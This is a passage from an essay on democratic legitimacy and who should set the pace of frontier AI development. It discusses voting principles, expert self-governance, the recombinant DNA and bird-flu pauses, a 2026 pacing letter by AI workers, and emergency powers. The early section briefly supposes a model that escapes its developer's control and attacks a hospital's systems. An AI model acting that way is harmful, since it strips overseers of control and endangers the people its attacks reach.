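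In Miller's view, merely having a stake in a decision entitles people to fair consideration, but not to a vote. Job applicants care a great deal about who gets the job, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Similarly, the employees of firms bidding for a government contract don't get to help award it.

The all-subjected principle leaves out anyone who is harmed by a decision without being ordered to do anything, as most victims of a dangerous model would be. If a Californian company trains a model that could escape its control, a hospital administrator in Jakarta has no claim under the principle to take part in that decision, because the company gives her no orders and no American statute binds her. This is true however large the risk to her is, and even if the model goes on to attack her hospital's systems.

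The principle even leaves out most Americans until a government makes a rule, because a company's own schedule binds only its staff.

Goodin objects that the all-subjected principle doesn't keep electorates small, because states already claim to bind foreigners abroad, for example by making it a crime anywhere in the world to counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism against them. Miller replies that a law that could only hypothetically apply to someone doesn't shape their life in the way that matters, and that states should mostly replace such laws with reciprocal arrangements. He is probably right about counterfeiting, which the administrator in Jakarta has never considered. His reply would be weaker for an American law that forbade foreign developers to train large models on American chips, because that law would constrain their daily work.

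In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) favour treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle. Being bound by a law is one serious way of being affected by it. But a yes-or-no test for membership still can't determine how much say each kind of effect should give a person.

### Influence in proportion to stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, so someone with no stake gets no power. A stake is the difference the available options make to how well someone's life goes. Money is only part of that, and strong feelings about an issue don't count by themselves. On this view, equal votes in a national election suit the special case where citizens have roughly equal stakes. They point out that every real election already weights people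 unequally, giving members of the electorate a weight of one and everybody else a weight of zero.

They also prove a small theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests do under option x, and let f be a concave function, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of f(I) across all voters always wins.

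To see how this works, take f to be the square root and suppose that three people vote on a delay:

| Voter | Interests if delay | Interests if no delay | Weight of vote | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 25 | 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Delay |
| First investor | 100 | 121 | 11 − 10 = 1 | No delay |
| Second investor | 100 | 121 | 11 − 10 = 1 | No delay |

The investors win by two to one with equal votes, but the worker wins by three to two when votes are weighted. The sums of the square roots also favor a delay, by 25 to 24. The theorem holds because the weights on each side are the gains and losses that the two options would bring. It also rules out cycles in which the voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

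Knowing how much people have at stake can't replace a vote, because officials still wouldn't know how those people would vote. They could know that the seriously ill have a lot at stake in AI without knowing whether those patients would rather have a cure sooner or a safer model later.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give experts no extra votes, though experts may persuade other voters with good reasons. They do count influence from charisma or reputation as part of a person's power, so a famous chief executive who sways a vote because people admire him has more power than his stake would justify.

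Unequal votes might also create unequal relationships between people. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". The article defends unequal weights against this objection when some people have more at stake than others. That seems right as long as the weights change from one decision to the next, because then nobody is permanently above anyone else. If officials gave the same people extra votes on everything, Kolodny's objection would be justified.

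Officials might also measure stakes badly or dishonestly. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a scheme by Goodin and Tanasoca that partly avoids this. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. A patient could use most of hers on the AI delay and none on fishing quotas. Nobody would have to assess her stake, but she would have less say in other decisions.

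### The case for bounded electorates

Miller thinks all of these proposals concentrate too much on who is included. A democracy also needs a domain (the place and people its decisions apply to) and a scope (the issues it may decide). Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and nobody calls that undemocratic. Miller adds that if the newly included people were a small minority, the majority might outvote them every time, or even harden its position.

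He argues that political equality works best in a stable group that decides many things together. Every vote has losers, but over a long series most people can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, provided their interests overlap enough that the same majority doesn't win each time. A one-off world vote on a twelve-month delay would give the losers no later votes to win.

Solidarity also matters, because people obey laws they dislike partly out of respect for fellow citizens who do the same, and they avoid imposing outcomes that others would find intolerable. This resembles Scharpf's point that majority rule needs a shared sense of "we". Miller thinks existing states often meet both conditions better than the alternatives, even though their borders are historical accidents.

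This is a good argument against a world electorate with power over everything, but a much weaker one for leaving foreigners with only Congress's goodwill. Fair consideration is hard to rely on when those who owe it face no penalty for withholding it. Miller himself allows that when neither of two units can act without serious repercussions for the other, they may need to merge, or decisions may need to move to a higher level. He also thinks rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without direct democratic control.

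Goodin makes a compatible suggestion, that outsiders vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federations divide up powers. A body with authority only over the pace of frontier AI would fit this model. It would still lack the long series of varied decisions that, in Miller's account, makes losing a vote tolerable, so it would need some other way to protect minorities.

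### Four hard cases

If a call-centre worker in Manila is replaced by an American model, the all-affected principle gives her a say in how fast such models arrive, but the all-subjected principle doesn't, because no American law binds her. Under proportional influence, she might have more say than an American who barely uses AI. But if the model is coming anyway, her stake in a twelve-month delay is roughly a year's wages and a year to look for other work, not her whole career. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options for this sort of reason. She could also press her claim with her own government, which could tax automation or pay for retraining. However, Tallberg and colleagues warn that the benefits and harms of automation may fall unevenly across groups, so it is risky to assume that her government will receive much of the gain.

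Limiting a say to people within a country's borders is harder to defend when patients are waiting for a treatment. Suppose a patient in Ohio and a patient in Nairobi have the same disease and the same prospects, and a year's delay imposed by Congress would kill them both. They have the same stake, but only the patient in Ohio can vote against the members of Congress responsible. Under the all-subjected principle, the difference is that American law governs her life in general. That is true, but it has very little to do with why either patient would object to this law.

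Everyone who might set the speed of AI development has a stake in it, since they would live with the risks and might need the drugs. It is therefore hard to see why a large stake should disqualify a patient but not a senator. Miller could compare the patients to job applicants, whose interests are too strong for them to judge fairly. But a selection committee works because its members aren't applying for the job, and no one could judge AI from outside in that way.

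Unlike Washington, countries with no AI industry could pass strict pacing laws without slowing anything down, because they have no frontier developer to regulate. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, writes that countries outside the United States and China could end up working within systems shaped largely by decisions they didn't make. These countries still have a substantial stake, since they share the dangers and may need the tools as much as anyone, while most of the profits go elsewhere. Miller's preference for negotiation between states would give them a place in the talks, but they may have nothing to bargain with. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and say that proportionality calls for some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

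People not yet born can't vote on any proposal, although they could greatly outnumber everyone who can. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that our decisions can't affect people in the distant future, so we can keep the all-affected principle without giving them a say. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a puzzle that lends this view some support. A large enough change in the economy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, delaying AI would lead to different people being born. None of them could complain that they would have been better off without the delay, since without it they wouldn't exist.

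This argument proves too much, because it would also excuse a decision that left everyone in 2150 miserable. It matters whether those people's lives go well, whoever they turn out to be, even if no particular person among them could have had a better life.

In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, Gosseries asks instead whether we rule future people. If a government owes a say only to the people it rules, then future people need one only if we rule them. An ordinary statute hardly seems to rule them, since they can repeal it. A permanent loss of control over AI would constrain them far more than any statute, but it isn't a rule, so the all-subjected principle doesn't cover it.

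Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that future people have interests and would have trustees vote on their behalf. They give this job to the whole electorate, because assuming that only parents care about posterity would be insulting and might become self-fulfilling. But they also say the right trustee is whoever is most likely to take proper account of the interests at stake, and the present electorate looks like a poor choice on the pace of AI. A sick seventy-year-old may have strong reasons to want AI developed quickly. Someone born in 2100 would lose almost nothing from a year's delay, so for them even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe would justify it. A separate trustee would have less of a conflict of interest, but someone would have to appoint it, and future people could never dismiss it.

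### A twelve-month delay under four voting rules

Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations vote on a proposal to halt training beyond the present frontier for twelve months. The choice of voting rule changes the balance of power enormously:

| | One state, one vote | Population | Economic output | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 26% | 74% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 17% | within the other 26% |
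| India | 0.5% | 18% | 4% | within the other 26% |
| European Union | 14% | 5% | 18% | within the other 26% |
| Africa | 28% | 19% | 3% | within the other 26% |
| Everyone else | 56.5% | 37% | 32% | within the other 26% |

The population and output shares are approximate values for the mid-2020s, with output at market exchange rates. In the first column, the EU's 27 members and Africa's 54 each have their own vote, and the members of either group might not vote together. The computing figure comes from Kumari, who cites a Fortune report on a White House document. It covers the world's computing capacity in general, so the American share of the capacity used for frontier training could be higher or lower.

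Who could win a simple majority vote depends on how votes are allocated. If they were allocated by computing capacity, the United States could decide alone. If they were allocated by economic output, the United States and the EU would together have 44 per cent and need a partner. If they were allocated by population, India, China and Africa would together have 54 per cent, enough to outvote the rest of the world. If each state had one vote, the African and EU states would together need only 16 more states to win.

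Giving each state one vote makes sense if the right to decide belongs to states as equal sovereigns. It also gives a resident of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, well over 100,000 times the voting weight of a resident of India. Weighting votes by population makes sense if every person has an equal claim, and it comes closest to the all-affected principle when people's stakes are similar. But governments would cast those votes, and some have no mandate from the people they would represent.

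Weighting each country's say by its economic output is plausible if those who contribute or could lose the most money deserve the most say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that older electoral systems excluded people without property partly on the ground that politics concerned only taxpayers. Weighting by output applies the same reasoning to countries, so the worker in Manila would count for less than an American doing the same job.

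The best defence of voting by computing capacity is that it resembles the all-subjected principle, since a delay would mainly restrict whoever owns the chips. But it gives the decision to those the limit is meant to restrain. It is also the closest of the four to the present situation. Kumari reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so if he cast the American vote, the proposal would fail even if everyone else supported it.

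Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal would add a fifth column, weighted by stake, but filling it in would require some agreement on how dangerous AI is. If there is a serious chance of a catastrophe that kills or disempowers everybody, nearly everyone alive has a similarly huge stake, and the column would look much like the one for population. If that chance is negligible, the remaining stakes are jobs, medicines and profits, which are spread very unevenly. People who disagree about the danger would therefore also disagree about how to divide the votes on the delay.

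## Whether researchers should govern their own field

If a fair division of votes depends on how dangerous AI is, it is tempting to leave the decision to the people best able to judge the danger. The argument from expertise goes like this:

1. Whoever understands AI best should set its pace.
2. Frontier developers understand AI best.
3. So frontier developers should set its pace.

*Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), the transcript of a 2018 talk, made an early case for self-governance by companies. Leung argued that governments write laws as if technology stood still and employ few people who understand AI, so they either clamp down out of fear or act too late. Companies, she said, have the experts, see new results as they happen and already work across borders. She also thought self-interest would keep them fairly well behaved, because a careless company invites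 costly regulation and loses customers and staff. For example, companies that make DNA to order began voluntarily screening for malicious customers, and the practice became US policy a couple of years later.

Leung's claim is weaker than the numbered argument. She wanted companies to lead while AI governance was taking shape, but said they would not be enough on their own and hoped for a system that was "publicly engaged and publicly accountable". Her example also involves an easier sacrifice, because a company can screen its orders and still sell DNA, whereas an AI company that slows down has less to sell.

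### Do developers understand AI best?

The second premise is partly true. Nobody outside a company knows as much about a training run as the people running it, and METR could estimate Anthropic's rate of improvement only because Anthropic gave it access. But governments know more than they did in 2018. Britain has since set up an AI Security Institute, and Leung herself became its chief technology officer.

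But choosing a pace also requires knowledge of labour markets, hospitals, biological weapons and how the Chinese government would respond. Developers have no special expertise in any of these.

Researchers can be skilled at building models and still know little about their dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many highly skilled respondents had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas worried least about catastrophe. People who already worry have more reason to read about safety, so this doesn't prove that learning about it makes people worry.

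Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The research project AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Researchers may well know more about AI than anyone else but still know little about when it will reach these capabilities.

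### From knowing to deciding

Even if developers knew best about everything relevant, it would still be doubtful that this gave them the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) called the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People sensibly defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate on someone comes mainly from the patient's consent.

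Estlund, a philosopher, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done. But he argues that other people can reasonably doubt who the knowers are, and that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. (He doesn't count the objections of people who are crazy or vicious.) In a 2006 reply on Cato Unbound to the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sympathetic to giving economists more power, Estlund wrote that some citizens could reasonably doubt that economists would rule better, and that this doubt alone defeats the justification, even if it is mistaken. It is even easier to reasonably doubt developers, since they would be ruling on their own products.

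Expertise still matters on Estlund's account. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, reach the right verdict more often than a coin flip would. Similarly, a body that set the pace of AI development without being able to learn from developers would have a weak claim to obedience. It could learn what they know by questioning them, without letting them decide.

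Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends giving more power to the knowledgeable, grants Estlund's point in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He argues instead that incompetent people shouldn't hold power over others. If Congress doesn't understand AI, Brennan's principle counts against letting Congress set the pace of AI development.

This would suit developers, who would keep their practical power if nobody else could take it. But Brennan's principle applies to them too. If a company's speed endangers strangers, and the company is a poor judge of what happens outside its laboratories, it is exercising power it isn't competent to hold.

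### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose every researcher agreed that a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Let L be how bad the catastrophe would be and B the value of the benefits people would lose by waiting. On a simple expected-value calculation, the delay is worthwhile if

0.01 × L > B,

that is, if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as losing a year's benefits. Someone who puts the ratio at 200 will want the delay, while someone who puts it at 50 will not. They agree completely about the science. Researchers can estimate the one percentage point, but knowing how models work doesn't tell them how to weigh a patient's lost year against a danger to everyone, or even whether multiplying the two numbers is the right way to decide.

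Vague wording can hide this second judgement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how frontier developers might halt work together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Almost anyone could agree with that, because each respondent decides how much danger is sufficient. An October 2025 statement against superintelligence kept the two judgements separate. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and "strong public buy-in".

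Developers also have a stake in how their field is governed. OpenAI put a non-profit in charge of the subsidiary that raised the money, so that the board could hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity despite pressure from investors. Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that this didn't work, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". According to the newsletter Transformer, Toner also said that Altman hadn't told the board about the launch of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, rejected Toner and McCauley's account.

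If Toner is right, expertise inside a company may not even reach the people who formally supervise the company. But the case against self-governance doesn't depend on her account. The public can discount advice from an expert who has a stake in the outcome, as people do when a garage recommends a new gearbox, though this makes no difference if the expert makes the final decision.

The interest doesn't always favour speed, either. A leading company might welcome a common limit that kept its competitors behind.

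### Polanyi and Kitcher

*The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is the best-known defence of self-governing science. Polanyi compared scientific progress to a group of people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. They do best if they all work in sight of each other, so that each can respond when someone else's piece opens up a new place. If they took orders from a single director, they would work hardly faster than the director could alone. Polanyi thought that no scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but that these parts overlap, so chains of scientists in overlapping fields maintain common standards across the whole.

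He also thought outsiders couldn't steer science towards useful results because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel when someone asked about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

Polanyi's argument explains well why a ministry shouldn't tell scientists which problems to solve, but it offers little help in deciding how fast they should go. If every researcher takes the next step as soon as it becomes possible, the field advances as quickly as it can, and no one is responsible for asking whether that is too quick. The argument also requires researchers to see each other's work, and frontier developers hide most of theirs.

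His scientists also depended on public money. WWU News' *How Academic Science Gave Its Soul to the Publishing Industry* describes the American version of this arrangement, in which academics choose their own research and judge its quality, and the federal government pays for most of it because companies won't fund undirected work. The government can stop paying, which gives it a check on researchers. Frontier developers want the same freedom but spend their investors' money, so the government largely lacks that check on them.

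In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued, against views like Polanyi's, that science has no purely scientific way to decide which questions matter. He imagined representatives of people with different outlooks meeting to choose a research agenda. They revise their initial preferences after learning from scientists what different lines of research might achieve and hearing what other people need. Experts estimate how likely each project is to succeed, and the representatives decide which results are worth pursuing and what moral limits to place on the work. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one such a group would choose.

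Kitcher's ideal is much better than a snap vote by people who know nothing about the subject, which he also rejects. Experts estimate the probabilities and everybody else decides how much each outcome matters, as the calculation about a year's delay requires. But the meeting he describes is imaginary, so a chief executive could claim that a well-informed public would have chosen exactly the delay that suits the company, and nobody could prove otherwise. The ideal can check developers only if somebody holds an actual meeting.

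### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists have twice stopped some of their own experiments and restarted them under new rules. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973, when splicing genes had become much easier, participants in a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

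In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signers urged caution about splicing animal DNA into bacteria but didn't ask for a halt. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, and the rest of molecular biology carried on.

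About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Most were molecular biologists, from the United States and about a dozen other countries, including the Soviet Union. A few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also came. The scientists replaced the halt with a scale on which riskier experiments needed stricter containment, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits.

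The original moratorium therefore lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied to institutions that took its money but not to private companies. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda to focus the meeting on laboratory safety. That probably helped the participants agree, but it also meant that a small group of experts chose which issues the public rules would address.

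In the summer of 1976, when Harvard was planning a high-containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to look into them. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, which the council wrote into local law. The residents neither panicked nor simply accepted what Harvard told them. The process was quite close to the meeting Kitcher later imagined.

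### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

The second pause began after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the key details out of the papers on this work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on any work that might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. Other flu research continued. Fouchier and Kawaoka signed the announcement, as did several scientists working in China.

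The 60-day pause lasted a year. Meanwhile the advisory board changed its mind and both papers came out in full. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries whose governments had settled the conditions for such work. Laboratories in the United States, or with American funding, still had to wait. The US health department introduced a special funding review for these experiments the following month.

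The government later decided this wasn't enough. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, more than three times as long as the researchers' own.

Both episodes support a modest version of the argument from expertise. Scientists saw the danger first and could stop within days, long before any legislature would have acted. They were worse at judging when to resume, since in both cases public bodies added conditions the researchers hadn't asked for.

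### Where frontier AI differs

Most of the scientists who paused worked at universities or public institutes. They risked losing a discovery to a rival, but they had no investors to answer to. The field was already becoming more commercial, however. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the July letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI, so by his standard it is too late for that field.

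Biologists also published their methods and results, so colleagues could often tell who was doing what. Frontier developers keep their training methods and schedules secret, which is why outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's delay.

Pausing also costs more in AI than it did in biology. Biologists could work on other experiments during the moratorium on gene splicing, but a frontier developer has to pay for its chips whether or not it trains on them. The expense does make a pause easier to coordinate, because hardly anyone can afford a frontier training run, whereas a competent graduate student could splice genes.

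Fewer countries would have to take part than in biology. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball of OpenAI says he thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But those two governments treat AI as a contest between them. The flu researchers on both sides of the Pacific, by contrast, had read each other's papers for years and could agree to stop without asking anyone's permission.

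### Who speaks for the field

Berg's committee could plausibly speak for molecular biologists, but it is much harder to say who could speak for the AI field. Company leaders disagree among themselves, as Zuckerberg showed when he declined to join Amodei and Altman in asking for a slower pace.

The largest attempt so far came from workers at frontier companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted to be able to slow AI down if that became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

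The signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) described the letter as having 1,324 signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

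Senior people signed in much larger proportions than their colleagues. Zvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed, been too busy or worried about their jobs. Not all the signers were researchers. The list includes a recruiter and an account executive.

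In the letter, many of the people who know AI development best wrote that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should decide the pace. These statements complicate the argument that developers should set the pace because they know best, since deferring to these experts would mean taking the decision away from their employers.

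Willison describes a rival letter from the same month that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as part of the long tradition of open-source software. Anthropic didn't sign it. A limit that relies on a few companies controlling their own models would be hard to apply to developers of open-weight models, so these developers have reason to distrust a limit designed by those companies. Chinese laboratories have even more reason, since the four employers with the most signatures on the pacing letter are all American.

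University researchers mostly express their opinions through surveys, which haven't shown a settled view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 675 answered a question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. They were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a rival getting ahead.

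| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Slightly more of the researchers surveyed wanted AI to speed up (38.4 per cent) than to slow down (34.7 per cent). But they were judging the pace of development in 2023, which had changed by 2026, and researchers have since become more worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Only about a tenth of those invited responded, and Portfolio notes that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

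In a more recent but much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A month later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may well be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop development also counted. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, the 40 per cent figure would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

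The difference between the 2023 and 2026 results can't be taken as a measured change of mind, because the surveys differed. The first asked about AI progress in general and the second about the most advanced systems, and Cybernews accepted authors of preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed. Wording matters here as much as it did for the forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a question on when to build artificial general intelligence, with four answers running from "never" to "as fast as possible". Respondents had no way to answer that the present pace is about right.

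A larger survey with better questions would give governments useful evidence, but it couldn't turn researchers into an electorate. Someone would first have to decide whether a doctoral student in Nairobi, an engineer in Hangzhou and a recruiter at Anthropic all belong to the field.

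## Whether urgency can replace a mandate

Surveying researchers properly would take months, and passing a law or negotiating a treaty would usually take much longer. If the danger is close, developers might say that nobody has time to give them a mandate and that they should act without one. The argument from urgency goes like this:

1. Rapid AI development may soon cause grave and widespread harm.
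2. Every legitimate procedure for setting the pace is too slow to prevent it.
3. A few companies or officials could slow development now.
4. So they may set the pace without a mandate.

Amodei argued for the second premise in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, he wrote, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. He welcomed policymakers' new interest in AI but worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

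Amodei didn't draw the conclusion in step 4. He granted that governments are often slow for good reasons, but asked them to speed up. He wanted them to be able to block a model's deployment, but only over four named risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. He also doubted that it was safe to entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who does not run a company, also accepts the second premise. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she wrote in August 2026 that the right approach would be a worldwide, in-person deliberation, but that there may not be enough time for one. She proposed starting with an online consultation through the big chatbots, which could within months produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. Slower deliberation would later amend or replace that draft.

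Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of voiding them. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional guarantee of the vote. If the danger is as near as she fears, corrections to the interim draft may come too late to matter.

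When a decision seems urgent, fewer people tend to be included in it. "We Must Act Now", a statement signed in July by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders, and mentioned society only once, as a beneficiary.

### What an emergency permits

Legislatures can act quickly. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after President Trump declared the pandemic a national emergency. *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses the pandemic to question the common view that only an executive free of the usual checks can act fast enough. Courts also kept working, and in April 2020 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a new law for its security service to keep tracking infected people's phones.

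Nearly everyone in Congress agreed that the pandemic called for money, whereas politicians disagree about whether to slow AI at all. That disagreement makes delay more likely, but it also means that the absence of a limit may be a decision rather than a delay. If a legislature has considered a limit and rejected it, a company can't call the legislature slow just because it wanted a different decision.

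Developers also help create the urgency they describe. In international law, this is a reason to reject a plea of necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. A single developer can reply that its competitors would keep the danger close whatever it did, but developers as a group can't say this, because if they all slowed down, a legislature would have more time to act.

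Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Someone who sees a neighbour's house on fire may break down the door without permission, but they may not then move in and run the household. The emergency permits an act that would normally be wrong without giving the rescuer a right to be obeyed. Similarly, urgency might excuse a company for acting before anyone has authorised it, but a further argument is needed to show that other developers must follow the company's schedule.

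### Four conditions on emergency power

Governments have long faced a version of this problem. About nine in ten national constitutions now contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency*. *The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) uses the classic model, the Roman dictatorship, to understand modern emergency powers. When the Senate saw a serious danger, it asked the consuls to name a dictator. He served for at most six months and was supposed to end the danger and then return power to the ordinary magistrates.

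Modern constitutional lawyers have added stronger review, which gives four conditions:

- Someone other than the holder of the power declares the emergency.
- The power ends on a set date.
- The holder uses it only to deal with the danger and restore ordinary procedure.
- Legislators and courts review what the holder did.

Many constitutions fall short of this. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) compares forty constitutions and finds that some regulate emergencies in detail while others barely mention them. France shows why the first two conditions matter. Its constitution lets the president decide that an emergency exists and then take exceptional powers himself. Charles de Gaulle did so in April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled. The rebellion collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

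The third condition doesn't fit AI very well. A Roman dictator could restore the consuls, but there is no ordinary procedure for setting the pace of AI development. The closest equivalent is a duty to help create one. A company or government that slows development because there is no time for a mandate should use the time it gains to seek one, and should give way when somebody with a mandate is ready to decide. Landemore's plan works this way, since each quick step gives way to a slower one.

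### Whether international bodies give the powers back

Emergency powers can outlast their emergencies. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines "authority leaps", in which international organisations suddenly take on new powers in a crisis. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise support for terrorists and freeze their funds. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but this order made general law for the world, without a public debate or an end date. The Council made general law again in 2004, 2014 and 2017.

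The World Health Organization also acted without a mandate during the SARS outbreak of 2003, when it issued travel warnings that its members had never authorised it to issue. Transmission between people stopped within months. In 2005 the members gave it a mandate by writing many of the new powers into its rules, largely because the intervention had gone well.

But organisations sometimes have to retreat. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article summarising his book, Kreuder-Sonnen describes the Security Council's blacklists of terrorism suspects, who faced severe sanctions and had no legal remedy. In 2008 the EU's top court struck down European measures that implemented the lists, and the Security Council gradually accepted constraints. The WHO also lost some authority after critics attacked its handling of swine flu.

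He attributes the difference to which side can make the more convincing case about proportionality. Organisations tend to keep their powers when people still feel threatened and the measures seem to work, and to lose them when the fear has faded and the measures violate widely recognised individual rights. The Council's strongest members wanted to keep both the lawmaking power and the blacklists, so their support can't explain why only one survived intact.

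If Kreuder-Sonnen's theory is right, a power to limit AI training would probably last. People are unlikely to feel safer while models keep improving, and the limit would mostly restrict companies, which attract less sympathy than a person with a frozen bank account. But AI companies can afford much better lobbyists than most blacklisted suspects. The theory also rests on only six cases, so it is more a reason for caution than a forecast.

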